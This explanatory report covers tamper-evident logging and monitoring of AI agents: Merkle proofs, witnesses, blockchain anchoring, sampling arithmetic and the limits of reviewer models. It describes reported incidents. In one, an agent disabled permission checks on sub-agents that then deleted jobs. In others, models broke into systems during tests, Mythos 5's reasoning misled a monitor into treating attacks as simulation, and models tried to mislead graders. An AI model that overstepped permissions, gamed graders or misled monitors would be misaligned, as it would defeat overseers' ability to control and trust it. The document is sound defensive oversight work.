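The firm that owns a log can rebuild all of it, even with hash chains and changing keys, and Zhao notes that verifying the March agent log could not rule this out. The firm could also keep two versions of the log, showing its client one that omits the email to the press and its insurer one that includes it. Both versions would pass every hash and signature check, and neither the client nor the insurer would have a reason to suspect a second version.

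Outsiders can detect both kinds of fraud if they keep checkpoints and compare them. With a hash chain, they need every entry between two checkpoints to check whether the new one extends the old one. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, reduces this to a few hashes.

### A tree over eight emails

To build a Merkle tree, a program hashes each entry separately, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. With the toy hash, each name starts from a total of zero, and the program combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 31, adding the right one and keeping the last three digits.

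| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | cole 165, press 987, dana 560, erik 543, faye 487, gina 621, hugo 741, ivan 306 |
| Pairs | 102, 903, 718, 277 |
| Groups of four | 65, 535 |
| Root | 550 |

The first pair gives 165 × 31 + 987 = 6,102, so its hash is 102. The firm signs the root and the number of entries together to make the checkpoint.

Suppose the client holds the checkpoint with root 550 and wants proof that entry 2 is the email to the press. The firm supplies the entry and three hashes: 165, 903 and 535. The client then takes these steps:

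1. Hash "press", which gives 987.
2. Join 165 and 987, which gives 102.
3. Join 102 and 903, which gives 65.
4. Join 65 and 535, which gives 550.

The result matches the checkpoint, so the entry is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. If the firm claimed that entry 2 was "paula", the same steps would give 484 instead. The client learns nothing about the other seven recipients except some hashes.

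A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. For example, an outsider might hold a checkpoint from when the log had six entries, with the root 733. When the log has eight entries, the firm supplies the hashes 65 (for the first four entries), 718 (for the next two) and 277 (for the last two). The outsider joins 65 and 718 to get the old root, 733. Joining 718 and 277 gives 535, and joining 65 and 535 gives the new root, 550. Both calculations use 65 and 718, so the first six entries are the same in both logs. If the firm had replaced "press" with "paula" in the meantime, the hash of the first four entries would have changed to 579. With a real hash function, the firm could not then find any set of hashes that leads to both roots.

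*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines these proofs for logs of any length. It also requires one marker before each entry and a different one before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

Doubling the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs 30 hashes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

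*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a tree with a hash chain for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event is in the chain takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. The same proof takes about 3 KB with the tree. On one processor core, their program logged 1,750 events per second and spent most of its time on signatures. It logged 10,500 per second when other machines did the signing. A firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a minute would need to log only about 167 per second.

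The tree can also prove that a search result is complete. In an extension that Crosby and Wallach describe, hashes in the tree are labelled to show, for example, that at least one entry below them is an external email. A reviewer searching for external emails can skip every branch without that label and still verify that the firm left no labelled entry out of the result. This works only if the labels are correct when the entries arrive, and the result will still omit any email that the harness never logged.

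### Certificate Transparency

Website security has relied on such trees since 2013 (McPherrin, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular key belongs to the site's address. If an authority makes a mistake or is tricked, an impostor can get a valid certificate for the bank's address.

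Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs and receive a signed receipt for each. Browsers such as Chrome reject a certificate that lacks receipts, so authorities have a strong reason to submit every one. The bank, or a monitoring service it hires, can then search the logs for certificates it never requested.

Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and the non-profit Let's Encrypt run logs, as do smaller operators such as Geomys and IPng. Many of the large operators also issue certificates, so they are partly logging their own conduct. Valsorda (2026) found in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that DigiCert's certificates carried receipts only from Google's logs and its own, while Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly among the available logs.

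Certificate Transparency logs receive entries about as fast as a large fleet of agents would produce them. According to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'*, that single log holds 1.54 billion entries and grows by 428,477 an hour, or about 7,100 a minute.

In September 2026, attackers who had taken over the internet registries of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa obtained at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. The certificates appeared in the logs between 22 and 27 September, and the certificate authorities had revoked all of them by 1 October, according to Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks*. The logs also contained unauthorised certificates for other global brands, and Google warned those brands.

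Detection takes much longer when nobody checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission, apparently for internal tests. Cloudflare monitors the logs itself, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders, about a year and a half after the first was issued. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledges that it should have caught them earlier.

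A log search that finds nothing can also be informative. In October 2026, a researcher showed that eight certificates belonging to the Indian authority eMudhra had private keys that anyone could guess. An attacker could have used them to issue certificates for any website. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* reported that the logs contained no sign of this. That is good evidence that it didn't happen, because browsers would have refused an unlogged certificate, as Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* points out. The evidence is weaker for software that doesn't require receipts. Two of the eight certificates were for signing programs, a use these logs don't cover.

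A firm could use the same rule for its agents by having the mail server refuse any agent's email that arrives without a receipt from the log. The log would then be complete, at least for emails that pass through that server. The log's operator would have to be independent of the harness, because otherwise the harness could issue receipts for entries it never stored.

The design of these logs has changed a lot since 2025. In the older design, the operator's server calculates each proof on request from a large database. In the newer "static" design, the operator publishes the tree as small files called tiles, and readers download the tiles they need and calculate the proof themselves. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which describes the idea, estimates that a proof from a log of 100 million records takes about 24 KB of tiles. That is many times the size of the proof's hashes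 alone, but a finished tile never changes, so anyone can copy and share it.

In 2025, Let's Encrypt announced that it planned to shut down its older Certificate Transparency logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs in production. Static logs usually add a certificate to the tree within a minute, according to a reply to Valsorda.

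MerkleMap, a monitoring service, rejects the new design in *Static Certificate Transparency* and disputes the cost savings. Let's Encrypt had put the cost of its older logs at close to a million dollars a year, but MerkleMap calculates that the database should cost at most $200,000. Rejecting the design could affect MerkleMap's own users, since *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* warned that monitors without support for static logs could miss some certificates.

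Neither design stops an operator from showing different versions of a log to different people, so readers have to trust each log, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge. Under *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft standard by Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), the certificate authority first adds a certificate to its log and collects countersignatures on the checkpoint from outsiders. The inclusion proof and signatures then become part of the certificate. SecurityWeek reports that Google plans to invite existing log operators to take part in early 2027.

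### How witnesses expose conflicting copies

A witness needs to remember only the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the firm sends a new checkpoint with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof, countersigns the checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. The witness learns how many entries there are and when they arrive, but it doesn't see the entries themselves, so it learns nothing about the emails.

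Suppose the firm shows its insurer the log with root 550, but shows its client the version in which "paula" replaces "press", which has root 484. A witness that has signed 550 as the root for eight entries will refuse to sign 484 for eight entries. It will also refuse any longer log built on the false version, because the firm can't produce a consistency proof linking that log to root 550.

Even without witnesses, the client and the insurer could expose the fraud by comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints have the firm's signature and the same number of entries but different roots, they are proof that anyone can verify, unless the firm can argue that someone stole its key. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that once the client has accepted the false version, every later checkpoint for that client must extend it, so one comparison at any later time is enough.

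Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one outside auditor is honest. That is enough if every checkpoint reaches this auditor. In practice, some witnesses may be offline, so a client might accept a checkpoint once a certain number of them have signed it. One honest witness may not be enough in that case.

With five witnesses and a rule that any three signatures suffice, the firm could get one version of the log signed by witnesses A, B and C and the other by C, D and E, so only C has to cheat. If the rule requires four signatures, the two groups share at least three witnesses, all of whom would have to cheat.

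| Signatures required out of five | Witnesses that two groups must share | Dishonest witnesses the rule can tolerate | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If a checkpoint needs signatures from k of n witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints share at least 2k − n signers. The fraud fails if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest.

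This calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. Five servers run by the firm's own cloud provider are closer to one witness than to five. In the email example, the client, the firm's insurer and its outside auditor would be natural choices, since each has its own reason to want a true record. Firms that distrust one another could also act as each other's witnesses. In *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, Maniatis and Baker (2002) proposed linking the histories of mutually distrustful services in this way.

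### How much history the owner can still rewrite

A witness can expose changes only to entries covered by its latest checkpoint. If the firm sends checkpoints every hour on the hour and an agent emails the press at 10:20, the firm has until 11:00 to delete the log entry for that email and recompute the hashes. The 11:00 checkpoint would then record the altered log, and every later proof would be consistent with it.

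At 10,000 actions a minute, the interval makes an enormous difference.

| Time between checkpoints | Actions the owner can still rewrite | Checkpoints per day |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Up to 14.4 million | 1 |
| One hour | Up to 600,000 | 24 |
| One minute | Up to 10,000 | 1,440 |
| One second | Up to 167 | 86,400 |

With a Merkle tree, frequent checkpoints require little data. At this rate the log reaches a billion entries after about 69 days, and a consistency proof is then still under 1 KB. A witness that received one every second would download less than 100 MB a day. Daily checkpoints are therefore hard to justify, since they would give the operator time to notice an embarrassing email in the log and discuss altering the record before the next checkpoint.

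Receipts can narrow the gap further. If the logging server signs a receipt for each email as it arrives and somebody outside the firm keeps it, that person can prove the entry existed even if the firm drops it before the next checkpoint. Someone still has to ask for the matching inclusion proof to discover that the entry is missing. Crosby and Wallach insist that every checkpoint must have some chance of being audited, because an owner who knows that nobody will check one can safely tamper with the entries it covers.

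### Anchoring agent logs on a blockchain

*Agent Flight Recorder* replaces the witnesses with a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business designed it for disputes between organisations that have never agreed on a neutral party.

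For each action, the recorder stores what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved, what ran and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent used, the versions of its code and any other agent that delegated the task. It deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid logging it. A hash chain links the events, and after every 100 events the recorder builds a Merkle tree over that batch. It then hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous batch:

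R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1))

M(t) is the root of batch t, and R(t) is the 32-byte value written to the blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches.

The recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key and stores them off the blockchain. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and learn nothing about the rest, provided the firm does not also hand over the key for the whole batch.

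*Agent Flight Recorder* reports tests on artificial logs of 10,000 events. The tree detected tampering at the last entry that the bare chain had missed, and it caught edits and deletions at all ten positions. Conflicting copies went undetected until the researchers added the blockchain, which exposed all ten. This result was almost certain in advance, because a changed batch has a different root and the test compared that root with the one on the blockchain. Storage was 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log.

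The structured fields also made the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for the safety check on one destructive command, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned only the relevant one. The researchers had planted the incidents and written the queries themselves, so searches in a real investigation may be less precise.

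The researchers estimated the cost by making 100 entries on a test network, measuring the computing work each required, and applying assumed prices. With one entry per 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

Under these assumptions, a firm with 10,000 actions a minute would pay about $3.30 a day to write an entry every minute on the cheaper network, or about $9,900 a day on Ethereum itself. Writing an entry every 100 actions would mean more than one entry a second and cost about $330 a day on the cheaper network, or almost $1 million a day on Ethereum.

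### A blockchain or a few named witnesses

The two differ little in cost if the firm uses a cheap network. Witnesses charge no transaction fees, but somebody has to run them, keep their keys safe and replace those that quit. *Agent Flight Recorder* rates other methods as cheaper per event but does not measure any of them.

Witnesses are probably faster than a blockchain. They can check a proof and reply almost immediately, whereas a blockchain entry has to wait for the next block and then for the network to treat it as final. Many of the cheaper networks also depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator has an outage, the agent keeps working, and its owner can rewrite a growing stretch of its history. Unavailable witnesses cause the same problem, which is a reason to have more than the minimum number.

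Both methods reveal only hashes, not emails. But an entry on a public blockchain is permanent, and anyone can see when it was made and by which account. If the firm makes one entry per 100 events, a competitor could count the entries and work out how busy its agents are. The firm could avoid this by making entries at fixed times. Witnesses can also learn the size of the log, but they can agree to keep it confidential.

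The main advantage of a blockchain is that a stranger can check the record without trusting anyone the firm chose. This advantage is limited because the stranger has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm. A firm that gave its client one account and its insurer another could still maintain two histories. The firm also has to hand over the events and the proofs. If it loses or withholds them, the stranger can learn from the blockchain only that a log once existed.

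*Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that methods without a blockchain may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. Most firms with a contract and a known client are in that position. For the March emails, sending a checkpoint every minute to the client, the insurer and the auditor, and requiring all three to sign it, would expose conflicting copies of the log as long as one of them was honest. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from several organisations deal with each other and nobody knows beforehand who will end up in a dispute.

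## Deciding which records to read

Witnesses make it hard for a firm to alter its log unnoticed, but someone still has to choose which of the millions of daily entries to read. Auditors face the same choice with large ledgers. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, lets them accept some uncertainty when the time and money needed to check everything would outweigh the harm a wrong conclusion could do.

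### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a share p of all entries is faulty. A randomly chosen entry is sound with probability 1 − p, so n random entries from a large log are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is at most 5% and the reviewer finds no fault, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below p. The sample size needed is therefore:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

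| Fault rate to rule out | Entries needed, all sound |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

*Missing data as data* describes a shortcut, the rule of three, that gives nearly the same answers. If a reviewer reads n entries and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 3/n. Auditors' tables also give similar results. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, 300 items without a fault give an upper limit of 1.0%, and a single fault among them raises it to 1.6%. HUD, the US housing department, rounds up slightly, setting a minimum of 65 items for the 5% case.

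The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the log, so a small sample is enough to detect common faults. If a firm picks 59 external emails at random and finds an approval for each, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all its external emails lacked one. The PCAOB gives 5% or less as a reasonable limit when an auditor relies heavily on a control. But in a log of 10,000 emails, almost 500 could still lack approval, and the firm promised its client that none would.

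Random sampling is impractical for finding rare harms because the sample has to be very large. Suppose agents take 10 million actions in a day and ten are harmful. A random sample of 59 actions has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of including any of the ten. A sample of 3 million would very probably include at least one, but would contain only three on average, so the reviewer would learn that something was wrong but still miss most of the harmful actions. If only one action was harmful, the reviewer would have to read 9.5 million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

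These calculations also assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. Auditors call the risk of overlooking a fault "nonsampling risk", and it remains even if they examine every item. A sample drawn from the log also cannot include actions that were never recorded.

### Selecting by risk

Reviewers can instead choose the records where trouble is likely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, calls this judgmental sampling. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) gives the example of 100 troubled loans, some of which the bank may have classified wrongly. The examiners take all four loans from the two riskiest categories and ten from each of the other two. Of these 24 loans, they find five misclassified, including all four of the riskiest. They can report those five, but they can't infer that about a fifth of the 100 loans are misclassified,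 because they deliberately favored the riskiest loans.

Auditors often combine the two methods by examining every item where an error would be unacceptable, such as a very large payment, and sampling the rest. A firm could do the same with its agents' logs by reading every payment above a certain amount, every irreversible action, and every first use of a tool. An unusual hour is a weaker reason to read a record, although an action taken in a user's name while that user was on holiday is worth checking.

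This approach misses records that match none of the rules. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, an agent used a permitted tool to email the raw invoice data to an approved recipient, so only the rule about irreversible actions would select that email. If the agents send 50,000 emails a day, that rule selects far too many for people to read.

A firm can misjudge where the risk lies when it chooses which records to monitor, as Anthropic did. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company monitored all the written reasoning from its most common agent harnesses and 25% of the high-impact tool calls from common coding harnesses. It monitored only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A firm that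 samples individual requests at that rate has an 18% chance of reading at least one request from a run of 100. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The same blog post describes a case that no selection rule could have caught, because Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

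A firm can favour risky records and still estimate the overall fault rate if it gives every record a known chance of selection. Suppose it reads one in ten irreversible actions and one in 10,000 of the others, choosing at random within each group. A fault in the first group then stands for about ten, and a fault in the second for about 10,000. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tests a refinement of this idea on 651 short administrative texts with sums of money attached. When people could read about 700 words, choosing texts by amount and length gave a typical error of $1.16 billion in the estimated total. When the selection also favoured texts on which AI readers disagreed, the error fell to $0.86 billion. This method improves the estimate of a total but does little to find one rare action.

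### Filters, clusters and the remainder

A keyword filter can search an enormous log quickly. Anthropic, for instance, cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million by searching for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Keyword filters work well only when the harm has to leave a particular string of characters behind. A search for "password" won't find an agent that opens a settings file and copies the login details under another name.

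Clustering can find unusual runs without a list of suspicious words. A program groups runs that use similar tools in a similar order, and a reviewer reads a few from each group, starting with the smallest. If 990 of 1,000 invoice runs read an invoice, match it and pay it, while the other ten also open the payroll folder, those ten form their own group. But a payment to a fraudster's account takes the same steps as a legitimate one, so it would fall in the largest group. A fault that every run shares would not stand out either.

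The most thorough option is to have software read everything. US auditors may already use software to test every item in a population, and the SEC notes that the amended auditing standards specify what they must do about items that need further investigation. A program can compare the amounts on an invoice and a payment exactly, but deciding whether an agent had a good reason to open a folder takes judgment, so a reviewer model has to do that part. It will miss some harmful runs and flag some harmless ones.

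Whatever filter the firm uses, it should also read a random sample of the actions the filter skipped. If a sample of 3,000 contains nothing harmful, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the skipped actions are harmful, but in 10 million actions that could still be almost 10,000. Sampling can therefore show that a filter fails on a whole type of run, perhaps because a software update changed the log's format, but it is unlikely to catch rare misses.

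Planted cases are more informative. If the firm inserts 59 harmful runs into the log and the filter flags all of them, the same formula gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of similar runs. This result doesn't cover kinds of misconduct that the firm hasn't thought of, because it can't plant them.

### Two reviewer models in a row

Reviewer models produce too many false alarms for people to check, so firms often have a second model examine what the first one flags. Suppose agents take 10 million actions in a day, ten of them harmful. If the first model flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 10,000 harmless actions and nine harmful ones on average. If the second model then flags 90% of those harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, people will have about 108 records to read, eight of them harmful.

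| Actions | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the first model | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Flagged by both | About 8 | About 100 |

People therefore receive about 108 alarms, of which eight are real. The second model misses about one harmful action but removes 9,900 false alarms, which is well worth it if people could not have read 10,000 alarms anyway.

Harmful actions are so rare that the false-alarm rate almost entirely determines the reviewers' workload. Tests of monitors often allow far more false alarms than a large firm could tolerate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much misuse a monitor catches when it may flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. If the 10 million actions came from 200,000 runs, that limit would allow about 20,000 false alarms a day.

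### When both models make the same mistakes

The figure of 108 depends on the two models making their errors independently. Two models may well stumble over the same harmless action, for example an administrator's script that looks like an attack. If they wrongly flag shares a and b of harmless actions, and their false alarms have a correlation of r, the share that both flag is:

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

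With r = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the 100 false alarms in the table. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) provides plausible values of r from a different task, in which AI systems look for errors in scientific papers. Two of the best systems tended to find different errors, with a correlation of 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers.

| Correlation between the models | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
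|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 0.04 | 8.1 | 1,358 | 0.6% |
| 0.27 | 8.3 | 8,591 | 0.1% |

These correlations concern errors found in papers, not false alarms about agents, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that the two-stage filter is very fragile, since a correlation of only 0.27 is enough for the second model to repeat 86% of the first one's false alarms. Before relying on a second model, a firm should measure that model's false-alarm rate on harmless actions that the first model flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary traffic could be wrong by a factor of 80 or more.

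The number of true alarms hardly changes, because the second model never receives the actions the first one missed. Shared blind spots matter more if the firm runs both models over the whole log and investigates whatever either one flags. In that case, 1% of harmful actions would get past both models if their errors were independent, and 3.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.27. This arrangement also produces about 110,000 false alarms a day, so few firms could use it on a whole log.

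The harmful actions may not be independent. A 90% detection rate is an average over many kinds of harm. If one agent repeats a trick ten times, the monitors might catch all ten or none. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, because they concluded from it that the model was in a simulation. A second monitor that read the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake. Giving the second monitor the mail server's records instead of the transcript would probably help more than switching to another company's model.

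### What machine reading costs

Providers charge for AI models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The cost of reading one run is:

tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

A reviewer model usually writes only a short verdict, so the first term dominates. If each of the 200,000 daily runs has 50 actions and each action adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, the reviewer model has to read 10 billion tokens a day.

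Prices differ widely between models. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) used AI to match classical texts with their translations. Its 75 million tokens would have cost about $8.30 at catalogue prices, or 11 cents per million. At that rate, reading all 200,000 runs would cost about $1,100 a day. With a model that charges $5 per million, it would cost $50,000. The experiment actually cost $2.03 because, through caching, providers discount text that a model has recently processed. Caching saves little when a reviewer model reads each transcript only once.

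A careful review costs more than a single reading. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the AI systems that ran on metered services cost between $0.34 and $2.41 per scientific paper. At those rates, reviewing all of 200,000 daily runs would cost $68,000 to $482,000 a day. Reviewing only the 10,000 or so flagged by a cheap first model would cost at most about $24,000, so the expensive model belongs in the second stage.

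Whether these sums are large depends on what the agents themselves cost. An agent's harness usually sends the model the whole history again at every step. Over 50 steps, the model processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000, which adds up to 1.275 million. Reading the finished transcript once takes 50,000 tokens, or 4% as many. But if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the agent's bill falls to the equivalent of 172,500 tokens, and a reviewer model with the same price adds 29%. One that charges a tenth as much adds 3%. (These shares would be lower if they included the text that the agent writes.)

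Reading is expensive when the reviewer model checks the whole history after every action, because it then processes as many tokens as the agent, or when the review is itself a long investigation. In *When Do Agents Help?*, adding an AI audit nearly tripled the agent's cost, from 1.8 to 5.2 times that of a single call to the model. The median time per text rose from 80 to 135 seconds. On passages the researchers had prepared in advance, they found no statistically significant improvement from the audit.

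The delay in reading records depends mainly on the rate limit, the number of tokens per minute that a provider lets a customer process. A firm whose agents produce 10 billion tokens of records a day has to read about 6.9 million a minute to keep up. If the limit is 2 million, each day's records take three and a half days to read. After a week the backlog would take about 17 more days to read, and an agent could finish doing damage before its records are read. The firm then has to pay for more capacity or read less.

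Reviews that use tools have a different bottleneck, which is the wait for tools to respond. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that 330 reviews by an AI agent took an average of 175 seconds each, most of it spent waiting. At that speed, a firm would need about 20 reviews running at all times to get through 10,000 alarms a day, which is easy to arrange. A three-minute delay in detection is short by an auditor's standards but too long to stop an email.

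### How many alarms people can judge

The number of alarms a reviewer can judge in a day depends on how much of each run they have to read. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that a trained person needs six to eight minutes to score a five-minute conversation with a voice agent. At seven minutes per alarm, a reviewer working seven hours a day can judge 60, so two people could handle the 108 alarms. But a transcript of 50,000 tokens has about 37,500 words and takes two and a half hours to read in full. A reviewer would finish fewer than three a day, and the same alarms would take 39 people.

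Reviewers tend to work from excerpts or summaries, often written by another AI model, and can't judge what these leave out. If the two reviewer models' false alarms are correlated, even seven minutes is too long. The firm would need 23 reviewers at a correlation of 0.04 and 143 at 0.27.

The same voice-agent paper proposes that AI models score every conversation while people check 10% of the results and judge the two most disputed criteria themselves. It estimates that the same number of reviewers could then handle 1,000 conversations a week, compared with 100 when three people score each one.

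AI companies have people review far less than that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 internal transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. AI then dismisses all but about 50 of these, so people read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. If staff also read 300 randomly chosen dismissals and found them all harmless, they could conclude that fewer than 1% of the dismissals were mistakes, but that could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes a week. OpenAI's published figures imply that its monitoring escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs for review.

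People also judge alarms less carefully when most of them are false, which is called alert fatigue. There is little published evidence about it among people who review AI agents. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for security agents, warns that many false alarms risk "approval fatigue" but doesn't measure it. Reviewers do have an incentive to stop reading alarms, since one who dismissed all 108 unread would be right 93% of the time.

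Anthropic had this kind of problem in 2026 with the environments in which it trains its models. Its automated monitors flagged flawed environments for people to judge, and by spring the flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say whether fatigue caused these mistakes, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

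An AI model that prepares a case can also sway the person who decides it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They suggest that companies plant flawed proposals among those sent to people for approval, and report how many are rejected. A firm could also do this with alarms. If it added twelve known harmful cases to the day's 108 alarms, one case in six would be harmful instead of one in thirteen, and the firm would learn how many of the planted cases its reviewers catch. At seven minutes each, the extra cases would take 84 minutes to review.

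## AI models as readers of logs

People never read most of a large log, so a review usually finds misconduct only if a reviewer model detects it. A reviewer model is normally an ordinary language model instructed on what to look for. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as now common for such a model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

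### How a reviewer model works

For the March emails, the instructions might describe the agent's job, quote the policy on approvals and list harmless behaviour to ignore. The review could then take these steps:

1. A program sends the reviewer model the instructions and a transcript, or part of one.
2. The model writes a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a short reason that points to a particular step. The email to the press might score 8, because the transcript contains a confirmation in the chat but no grant.
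3. The program flags every transcript that scores 7 or more.
4. A second model reads each flagged transcript along with the first model's reason, and either dismisses the flag or passes it to a person.

A lower cut-off catches more misconduct but raises more false alarms. The second model could also check the grant log to see whether anyone had approved the email.

A reviewer model can judge only the parts of a log it receives. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors, which used Claude Opus 4.6, read only what the agent wrote, while another, which used Claude Opus 4.8, also read what the agent had received. If an agent deleted a folder, only the Opus 4.8 monitor could check whether the user had asked for that.

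The instructions also have to fit the kind of problem the model is looking for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies that monitoring can detect. A model can recognise an unauthorised email by comparing it with a policy, but to recognise a mistake it has to work out what the right result would have been.

### Anthropic's retest of its monitor

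In September 2026, Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts first, and a second stage filtered its flags. Anthropic had built the monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions such as these.

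The company also tested a live check, the classifier in its coding product's "auto mode", which can block an action before it runs.

| Agent in the incident | Offline monitor | Live check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions with the agent's reasoning, about 50% without it | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
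| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but only because of what the agent wrote about the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim and treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

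The difference matters even more if a firm monitors only a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and the monitor reads a random 0.2% of them, the rate Anthropic used for some of its internal traffic. A monitor that flags half of what it reads has a 63% chance of flagging at least one action from the run, while one that flags 1% has a 2% chance.

Anthropic does not report how often the monitor flags harmless runs when it can't see the agent's reasoning. This rate matters because legitimate security testing also consists of actions that look like attacks, and the monitor may need the agent's explanation to distinguish the two. The 50% figure therefore shows that the reasoning misled the monitor in this case, but not that monitors work better overall without it.

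### Letting the agent explain itself

Anthropic's result supports treating an agent's reasoning as evidence no stronger than management's explanations. A reviewer model that reads the agent's reasoning alongside its actions may adopt the agent's view of the situation, as Andersen adopted the view of WorldCom's managers.

The incident with the internal research model, by contrast, is a reason to keep the agent's reasoning in the transcripts. The monitor flagged the incident only because the agent noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. It did not flag the user's messages, the tool calls or their results, perhaps because these didn't make clear that any harm had occurred. If Anthropic had removed the reasoning from every transcript, it would probably still have caught Mythos 5 but missed this model.

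OpenAI also found reasoning valuable in its investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. Its models had sometimes tried to mislead the programs that graded their work, and they wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning. A reader who had only the final answers could easily have missed them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Visible reasoning may also become rarer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

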